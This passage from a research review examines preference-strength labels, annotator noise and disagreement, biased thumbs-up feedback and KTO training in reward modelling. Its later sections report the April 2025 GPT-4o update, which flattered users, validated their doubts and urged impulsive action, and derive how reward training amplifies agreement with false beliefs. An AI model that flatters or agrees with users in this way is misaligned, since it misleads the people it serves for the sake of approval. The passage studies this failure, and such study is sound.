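where p is A's win rate and m(A) and m(B) are the average stated strengths among those who chose A and B. This gives ln(0.6/1.2), or −0.69. For an isolated pair, the scaled loss thus puts the answer with the higher average utility first, provided stated strengths are proportional to differences in utility. The size can still be wrong. If everyone marks a preference as slight, or everyone marks it as strong, m cancels out and the gap is the ordinary log-odds.

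Wang and colleagues tested the losses on 6,766 training pairs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the reward models ranked answers correctly on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons. They also tried versions that started from a model trained on helpfulness ratings, and used each loss in DPO:

| Loss | RewardBench, trained from scratch | RewardBench, after training on ratings | Arena-Hard score of the DPO chatbot |
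|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The researchers think the scaled loss did best because it learns more from pairs that clearly differ, without assuming that the reward gap is at least as large as the margin. The words "much better" don't imply a gap of 3. The scaled loss may also have done best because annotators probably make fewer mistakes about clear differences, so it gives more weight to more accurate labels. In that case, the benefit would come from reducing noise, not from measuring importance.

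RewardBench tests only the order of answers, so it could not show whether reward sizes had improved. The DPO chatbots were practically tied on Arena-Hard, given an uncertainty of almost 3 points in each score. The experiment also excluded much of the disagreement that the scaled loss should help with most. Annotators' raw verdicts had an agreement score of only 0.489, where 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread or evenly balanced verdicts, which raised the score to 0.878. These steps would often have removed a single annotator's strong minority preference from the data.

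### What ties and slight preferences add

According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose between four levels of strength, but training treated the top two as the same and left out the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each verdict into a number Z between 0 and 1 and minimise

−Z·ln σ(Δ) − (1 − Z)·ln(1 − σ(Δ))

A clear win for A has Z = 1, a tie has 0.5, and a slight preference for A might have 0.75. The best reward gap is 0 for a tie and ln 3, or about 1.10, for that slight preference. A single graded label can therefore have a finite best gap, which a single binary label never has.

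This method requires the labels for a pair to average to its true win rate. If 80% of people prefer A, for instance, annotators who can report ties could give 60% clear wins for A and 40% ties, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With unlimited data, such labels lead to exactly the same rewards as binary ones, but they vary less. In this example, the variance is 0.16 for binary labels and 0.06 with ties, so it takes about 2.7 times as many binary labels to estimate the win rate equally well.

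Labels that meet this condition only estimate the win rate more efficiently, so they cannot fix a reversal or distinguish a harmless typo from dangerous medical advice. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. An annotator who followed this instruction would mark a spelling correction as clearly better, because almost everyone prefers it. Calling it slightly better would violate the condition, but the resulting gap of 1.10 would be closer to how much the correction matters.

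In their experiments, a reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied win rates, from which the researchers drew labels that met the condition. They trained small reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
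| Exact win rates | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. However, on new pairs from the same source as the training data, accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between kinds of label.

A second experiment kept the number of labels fixed at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. This had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy until all the labels were ties, when the models learned nothing. But ties greatly reduced exaggeration. Liu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the large reward model's win rates, using a loss on which always predicting 50% scores 0.69. Without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48 because their predictions were far too confident, so a model can rank answers well and still predict win rates worse than a constant guess of 50% would. With 25% ties and the same total number of labels, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

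### Timing the choice

Raters need not report strength at all if developers can infer it from how quickly they choose. Most reward-learning studies of response times use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility difference Δ, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary b and B when it reaches −b. The probability of choosing A is then σ(2bΔ), as in the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness of 2b, and the average decision time is

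average time = b·(2P − 1)/Δ

where P is the probability of choosing A. With b = 1/2, increasing the difference from 4 to 8 raises the win rate from 98.2% to 99.97%, which takes a huge number of votes to detect. The average decision time falls by almost half.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use response times to estimate large reward gaps. Their method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and average response times, then refines the rewards with a loss on which small errors in the rough estimates have little effect. They prove that, for linear reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are available. Their method also had lower error than learning from choices alone in a test with about 500,000 AI-generated images from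 an existing dataset. They simulated both the choices and the response times in this test with the drift-diffusion model.

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward function, and the simple formula can fail when raters disagree. In the tax-rule example with b = 1/2, solving the formula for Δ with the average choice and average time of all raters gives −0.21. The sign is still wrong because the averages mix fast, strong choices with slow, weak ones.

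*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each choice into an estimate of preference strength before averaging. The paper derives a weight for each response time so that a person's weighted choice equals, on average, their utility difference. Averaging over raters then gives the correct 2.0 in the tax-rule example, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. With enough data, the method finds the option with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1, and it avoids the lower bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for methods that use only votes.

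All raters must share the same boundary b, but the developer doesn't need to know it in advance and can infer it from the distribution of very fast responses. Because this method makes much stronger assumptions about how people decide than the test by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, it can overturn a majority, while that test can only confirm one.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated average preference with a target based on separate Bradley-Terry fits for each person. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are close to perfect, so disagreement did little harm in this dataset. The task involved only two features, the amount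 and the delay.

Response times may also help with personalisation. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that infer a new person's reward function from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that this cannot work for every possible person with binary labels alone, but that adding response times makes it possible, again under the drift-diffusion model.

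### A test on real annotators

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions. They compare response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator, and use only their order. The fastest choice in a group should have the largest reward gap, the next fastest the second largest, and so on. For two choices with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, of which the first was faster, training maximises

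[e^(Δ₁)/(e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1)]·[e^(Δ₂)/(e^(Δ₂) + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary pair with a gap of 0, which must come last. If a group contains only one choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can mix timed and untimed labels.

In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. A method that assumed one fixed relation between response time and preference strength did worse than one that ignored response times.

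Kaufmann and colleagues then tested response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. The response times did not help. The researchers suspect this is because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and justify their verdicts, all of which took time. A simpler task might give a different result, but reading long answers would still take up much of the recorded time.

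The same pairs had other measures of strength. Using annotators' own ratings of each preference as slight or clear improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement, like a win rate, measures how predictable a choice is, which can be high even when the difference is as small as a typo.

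Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a control model with random strength rankings. On new MultiPref pairs, this model beat a Bradley-Terry model trained for the same number of passes through the data, presumably because the ranking loss limits overfitting. Such a control matters for any experiment that changes both the labels and the loss, including Whitfill and Slocum's.

### Cost and exaggeration

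Estimating preference strength by collecting more votes is expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating a win rate between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 votes per pair, depending on the required confidence. They instead train a first reward model on binary labels and keep only the pairs with large reward gaps. This improved the final chatbots, but it cannot recover any importance that the binary labels missed.

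Asking raters directly how strong their preferences are takes much less work. Whitfill and Slocum's raters reported that naming a price made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer. Recording response times takes almost no work, although Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet include them.

The largest model in any of these training experiments was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. Even in that experiment, the strength labels clearly improved only the reward model. Neither Echenique and colleagues nor Sawarni and colleagues tested their methods on text. Today's chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters may find it harder to say how much the remaining ones matter.

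Strength labels also give people a reason to exaggerate. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) explains why this is hard to avoid when people vote on a shared outcome. Doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of her preferences, even between gambles. If reporting doubled utilities changes the outcome, she can manipulate it by misreporting. Honest voting therefore requires a rule that ignores strength, but an efficient outcome depends on strength. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves that no voting system without payments can guarantee both honesty and efficiency, except by letting one person decide everything.

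Users and organised groups are the main concern when people exaggerate their preferences to influence a chatbot, because paid annotators have little reason to care which chatbot results. Dividing each person's reports by the spread of those reports removes the benefit of inflating every number, but someone who cares mainly about political answers can still report large amounts for those and almost nothing for everything else. Real payments would make exaggeration costly, but would give rich people more influence. Response times are easy to manipulate once people know how developers use them. In Echenique and colleagues' method, halving the response time of an already very fast choice roughly doubles its weight.

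## Audits of annotators' labels

Simulations show how noise and disagreement would affect a learned reward, but not how much of either occurs among real annotators. Win rates can't separate the two. If 75% of votes favor response A over response B, each rater may have a 75% chance of choosing A, or three quarters of raters may always choose A and the rest always B. In both cases, two randomly chosen raters agree 62.5% of the time. Having the same raters judge the pair again can distinguish the cases, because inconsistent raters repeat their own verdict only 62.5% of the time, while raters with fixed opinions always repeat theirs.

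More generally, let p_i be the chance that rater i picks A. If repeated judgments are independent, then

same-person agreement − different-person agreement = 2 × (variance of p_i between raters)

The difference is zero if the raters are interchangeable, and it grows as their preferences diverge. Separating noise from disagreement in this way requires repeat judgments by the same people and judgments of the same pairs by different people.

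### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often participants repeated their own judgments. Participants first compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal memories and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

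People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would give the same verdict twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which matches the observed rate if none of the changed verdicts were ties. The form allowed ties, so outright reversals were probably rarer than the remaining 32%. The sample is small, so the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although random utility models predict a difference in this direction.

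Agreement between different people is in the same range as people's agreement with themselves. *DMoERM* (2024) puts agreement between people at 60% to 75% in early preference datasets. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and annotators hired from the general public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. These figures are hard to compare with those for self-agreement because the tasks were different and, in the memory study, each participant saw answers to their own questions, so nobody else judged the same pairs. If the figures were comparable, they would suggest that people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, which would leave little room for lasting disagreement.

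People can probably judge similarity more consistently than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reversed order, their rating never changed by more than one point.

Researchers can also look for stable differences between raters without repeating any item. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) split the emotional scenarios each person had rated into two random halves and measured how that person's ratings departed from other people's in each half. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Most of the variation between raters was therefore not random. The same method could test whether an annotator who likes short answers more than others do in one half of the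 data also does so in the other half.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes in two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. One was MultiPref, the 10,000-pair dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues later used to test response times. The other was HelpSteer2, in which annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs, including highly contested pairs left out of the original release. The paper counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

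They then read random samples of contested pairs and assigned each pair one or more of ten causes:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
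| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

The samples contained only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so many of these percentages could be off by ten points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators or having them judge the pairs again. An annotator torn between a short answer and a thorough one may choose differently on different days, and they would still classify the pair under "length".

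In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative. However, the labels distinguish only slight from significant preferences, so they can't show whether a minority's preferences are strong enough, relative to the majority's, to cause a reversal. The evidence for disagreement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the kind of skew that makes a majority wrong.

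In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages and interviewed them about their reasons. Reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves, was only 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the criterion. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In the interviews, they described different clinical priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some of this may be a difference in strictness, which would cancel out in pairwise comparisons, but different priorities would also lead them to choose different answers.

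### How reward models score contested pairs

An ideal reward model would assign small reward gaps to contested pairs and large ones to pairs on which people agree. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' numerical scores, had an average gap of 1.57 for agreed pairs, 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The average gap for the strongly contested pairs was 85% of that for the agreed pairs.

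They also measured how well the size of the gap identified strongly contested pairs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority verdicts or on every vote. Training on every vote did make the models less confident overall. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average predicted win rate of the favoured answer fell from 79% to 67%, which is consistent with the exaggeration that majority labels produce in theory.

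Modelling a range of rewards for each answer helped. The mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 on MultiPref, but it picked the answer that annotators preferred only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues improved it by training on ties and stated strengths and by treating a rater's opinions of two similar answers as related. Their version scored 0.62 and picked the preferred answer 66% of the time, as often as the best standard model. It is therefore useful for flagging pairs for closer inspection, though it still misses many contested ones.

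*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied what a reward model learns from such labels. It compared an open-source reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. With other features equal, harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. Eloquence was not one of the dataset's two goals, but it still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40.

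In 26% of the pairs, the trained model still gave the higher reward to the answer that the human had rejected. Many of those labels may be wrong or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the model's ranking had matched that label both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the ranking had contradicted it both times. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. If people pick their usual favourite only 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model would contradict 20% of the labels, so 26% isn't necessarily alarming.

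Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the dataset without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When a preferred answer lost its positive tone, the odds that the model would switch to ranking it below the rejected answer rose by 13%. This effect is small, and it depends on GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels, some of which changed when the researchers used a different language model.

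### Inconsistent raters and harm labels

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. Their evidence comes from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, not binary judgments.

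PRISM contains some exact repeats. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 such cases and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference. They selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's broader figures for PRISM conflict. The inconsistency rate is 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in the main text, but 55% of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold.

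PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it contains three pairs of prompts that the researchers consider equivalent:

| Request, worded in two ways | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

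Many raters changed their scores considerably for both the app and the reactor. The changes almost cancelled out for the app, but they lowered the reactor's average by 15 points, so using more raters would not remove the effect of the wording there.

The paper's best-known result comes from sorting raters by consistency. Three language models assigned the prompts to themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

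inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are as scattered within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate group of bad raters.

This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments. Suppose the privacy theme contains one question about where a bank's chief executive studied and another about the personal details a school keeps on its pupils. A rater who scores them 5 and 80 looks less consistent than one who gives both 80, although the first rater makes a sensible distinction.

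The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half's. If both halves contribute equally, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by half that difference, about 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the full 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering raters by consistency affects binary labels. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 changed labels when only the more consistent raters are kept and 11 when only the less consistent ones are. If the 18.6% refers only to the 17 labels, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and keeping only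 the more consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some close labels, so comparing against random halves would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

Filtering shows that the labels depend on whose ratings count, but not that the discarded ratings are wrong. The less consistent raters were more permissive, and there are at least two possible reasons. They may believe that most of these requests are harmless, in which case filtering removes a minority view. Or they may answer carelessly. If a prompt deserves a 90, a careless rating can be 90 points too low but only 10 points too high, so carelessness on very harmful prompts would add skewed noise to the labels and look like permissiveness.

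Repeat judgments could help distinguish the two explanations, since people with a settled permissive view should give similar scores when asked again. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 raters, which makes it less likely that filtering mainly removes one social group. Filtering could still remove people with unusual views on AI harm, since they need not belong to a distinct group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

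### Beliefs and moods that raters share

Errors that raters share are especially harmful because averaging doesn't remove them. One possible source is raters' beliefs about the AI. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a self-driving car by choosing between videos of fast and cautious driving. Some participants, selected at random, first saw a video of the car driving well. Others first saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video.

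Participants who had seen the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so it may not apply to hesitant choices. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that beliefs about an AI can change preferences. Raters who overestimate a chatbot might similarly reward an ambitious style of answer that it can't produce reliably, though the driving study didn't test this.

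The raters' emotional state is another possible source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises their chance of preferring such an answer by δ, its overall win rate rises by f·δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% win rate becomes 53%, and the reward gap becomes 0.12. With a tilt strength of 5, this gap would multiply the original odds by 1.8.

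These numbers are illustrative. The paper, first released in July 2026 and revised in September, reports no measurements of preference raters, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers. It makes five predictions and proposes a plan for testing them. One prediction is that a rater's liking for validating answers increases with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this, and a change over time would not confirm the cause on its own, because the tasks may change as well.

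### What public datasets leave out

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because they include ratings of similar prompts by the same person. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or time records needed to test raters' consistency. MultiPref has four verdicts per pair but no planned repeats, and the memory study has repeats but only one person per pair. Without both repeats and several raters per pair, researchers need assumptions to separate stable opinions from errors. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), for example, assumes that all raters have the same error rates. That is hard to reconcile with the wide range of consistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found, although their measure also reflects real distinctions between prompts.

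The missing data would be cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would cost $250. Twenty repeats measure one person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points, but 2,000 repeats from 100 people would measure the group's to within about 2. If several people also judged each repeated pair, the variance formula could be used to estimate how much they disagree. If raters matched their own earlier verdicts 80% of the time and each other's 65% of the time, the variance would be 0.075, meaning that a rater's chance of picking a given answer would typically differ from the group average by about 27 percentage points.

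## Thumbs-up signals in chatbots

A developer can pay annotators to judge the same pair twice, but chatbot users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when they choose to. Developers still value these ratings because they come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on a new reward based on these ratings, and withdrew it within days.

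### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic (it tried too hard to please). Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

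OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

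The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because it also measured success partly by thumbs ratings. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model gets a higher reward in training and a better result in the trial.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspects

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it changed, what its tests found and how the model behaved. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs feedback likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that trained the same model without the thumbs reward and compared the two.

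OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so the update may have given them a new role rather than introduced them.

A small calculation shows how an added reward can weaken an existing one. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the combined gap is

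−1·(1 − w) + 1.5·w

With w = 0.2, the flattering answer still scores 0.5 points lower than the other answer. The two tie at w = 0.4, and the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points at w = 0.5. If flattery had no effect on the thumbs reward, adding that reward would still have reduced the penalty for flattery, to 0.6 points at w = 0.4, but could not have reversed it. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

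### Why random clicks are a poor explanation

Balanced errors in the clicks would have shrunk the reward gaps without making the thumbs reward favour flattery. The model's behaviour shifted towards flattery, which suggests that the errors were one-sided.

One weakness of this argument is that diluting the primary reward with pure noise would also have made GPT-4o more sycophantic if the model already tended to flatter and that reward was holding the tendency back. The trial with users is better evidence, because random clicks average out over many people and the more sycophantic version still did well. Users may have liked its fresher data or improved memory, but they clearly didn't mark it down for flattery enough to outweigh those improvements.

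Someone who clicks thumbs-up on praise for a bad business plan probably does like the reply at that moment. The click records their opinion correctly, but the opinion is mistaken because the reply feels better than it turns out to be. Presumably, far fewer people make the opposite mistake of approving of criticism that they later find too harsh.

Seeing only one reply, with nothing to compare it to, may make the problem worse. The user with the business plan never sees the candid reply that might have saved them money. Users also differ in how good a reply must be to earn their approval, as with other yes-or-no ratings. OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

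### The users who never click

Most users leave no verdict at all. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied with a reply, and let c₊ and c₋ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user click. If everyone who clicks does so honestly, the share of thumbs-up among the clicks is

q·c₊/(q·c₊ + (1 − q)·c₋)

With 80% of users satisfied and dissatisfied users ten times as likely to click, only 29% of the clicks are positive. In log-odds, the effect is a simple shift:

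observed log-odds = ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln(c₊/c₋)

If c₊/c₋ is the same for every reply, selective voting shifts all scores by the same amount and leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some replies draw reactions more often than others. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a candid reply and 60% with a flattering one. Dissatisfied users click 2% of the time in both cases. Satisfied users click 1% of the time after the candid reply but 3% of the time after the flattering one, because praise makes them feel generous. The candid reply then gets 54% positive clicks and the flattering one 69%, which reverses their order even though every click is honest.

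Treating silence as disapproval, as Han and colleagues did with messages that got no heart, doesn't solve this problem, because satisfied users are often silent too. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify the user messages that followed 10,000 chatbot replies. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% contained criticism, which leaves about 1% for praise. Some of the criticism was unjustified, such as complaints about correct refusals. These are written messages, not clicks, but they suggest that satisfied users give feedback much less often than dissatisfied ones.

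In simulations for *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), a simple average of the feedback missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed outside estimates of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outweigh them. Versions with only weak assumptions about clicking were still off by 22 to 33 points. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on noisy single-answer feedback, also assumes that the error rates generally can't be identified from the noisy labels alone, so it adds a small set of clean labels. A developer could get such labels by asking a random sample of users for a judgment and following up with those who don't answer.

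### Training on single verdicts

The method that *KTO* introduced for single labels in 2024 is called Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let

ℓ(y) = ln(π(y)/π_base(y))

measure how much more likely training has made answer y, and let z be the average of ℓ over the chatbot's own answers, which serves as the reference point. The losses for the two kinds of label are

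thumbs-up: w₊·[1 − σ((ℓ(y) − z)/κ)]

thumbs-down: w₋·[1 − σ((z − ℓ(y))/κ)]

where w₊ and w₋ are weights and κ has the same role as in DPO. Each answer thus competes with the chatbot's average answer instead of a particular rival.

The weights determine how much approval an answer needs for training to make it more likely. If a share p of the answer's labels are positive and z stays fixed, this happens when w₊·p exceeds w₋·(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds w₋/(w₊ + w₋). *KTO* recommends making the total weight of the positive labels 1 to 1.5 times that of the negative labels. At a ratio of 1, the threshold is the overall approval rate. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, an answer therefore needs more than about 9% approval at a ratio of 1, and more than about 6% at a ratio of 1.5.

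The threshold falls with the average, so a general reluctance to click thumbs-up does no harm. But with z fixed, the loss keeps falling as ℓ grows, whether the answer is one point or forty points above the threshold. The method therefore preserves the direction of a preference but not its size, as did the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues tested.

The method also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the chatbot has already learned, because the logistic curve is nearly flat far from its centre. When (ℓ − z)/κ is −4, a thumbs-up has only a fourteenth of the influence it has at 0. This helps against scattered mistakes but not against approval of flattery, since those labels agree with each other.

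In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat DPO. On one dataset, Mistral-7B trained with the method on one answer per prompt beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% when trained with DPO on complete pairs. Each figure had a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the two were roughly tied, but the first model had used 72% less data. The labels came from existing comparisons, with each chosen answer counted as good and each rejected one as bad. The experiments show that training can work without pairs, but they don't test what happens when users decide whether to vote.

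### How a reward gap becomes agreement

Shortly after the GPT-4o episode, nobody had a precise account of when training on feedback makes a chatbot more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply one. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. With the policy formula used throughout reward learning, the chance of agreement after training is

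E[A·e^(κr)]/E[e^(κr)]

where E is an average over the answers of the untrained chatbot. If κ is small, e^(κr) is approximately 1 + κr, and the expression becomes

(E[A] + κ·E[A·r])/(1 + κ·E[r]) ≈ E[A] + κ·(E[A·r] − E[A]·E[r])

The last bracket is the covariance of agreement and reward, so

change in agreement ≈ κ·Cov(A, r)

A small push towards reward thus makes the chatbot more agreeable exactly when agreeing answers tend to have above-average rewards. If the untrained chatbot agrees with probability a, and agreeing answers score g higher on average than the others, the covariance is a·(1 − a)·g. The next table compares this estimate with the exact result when every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every other answer:

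| Tilt strength κ | Start at 30%, estimate | Start at 30%, exact | Start at 1%, estimate | Start at 1%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.1% | 32.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
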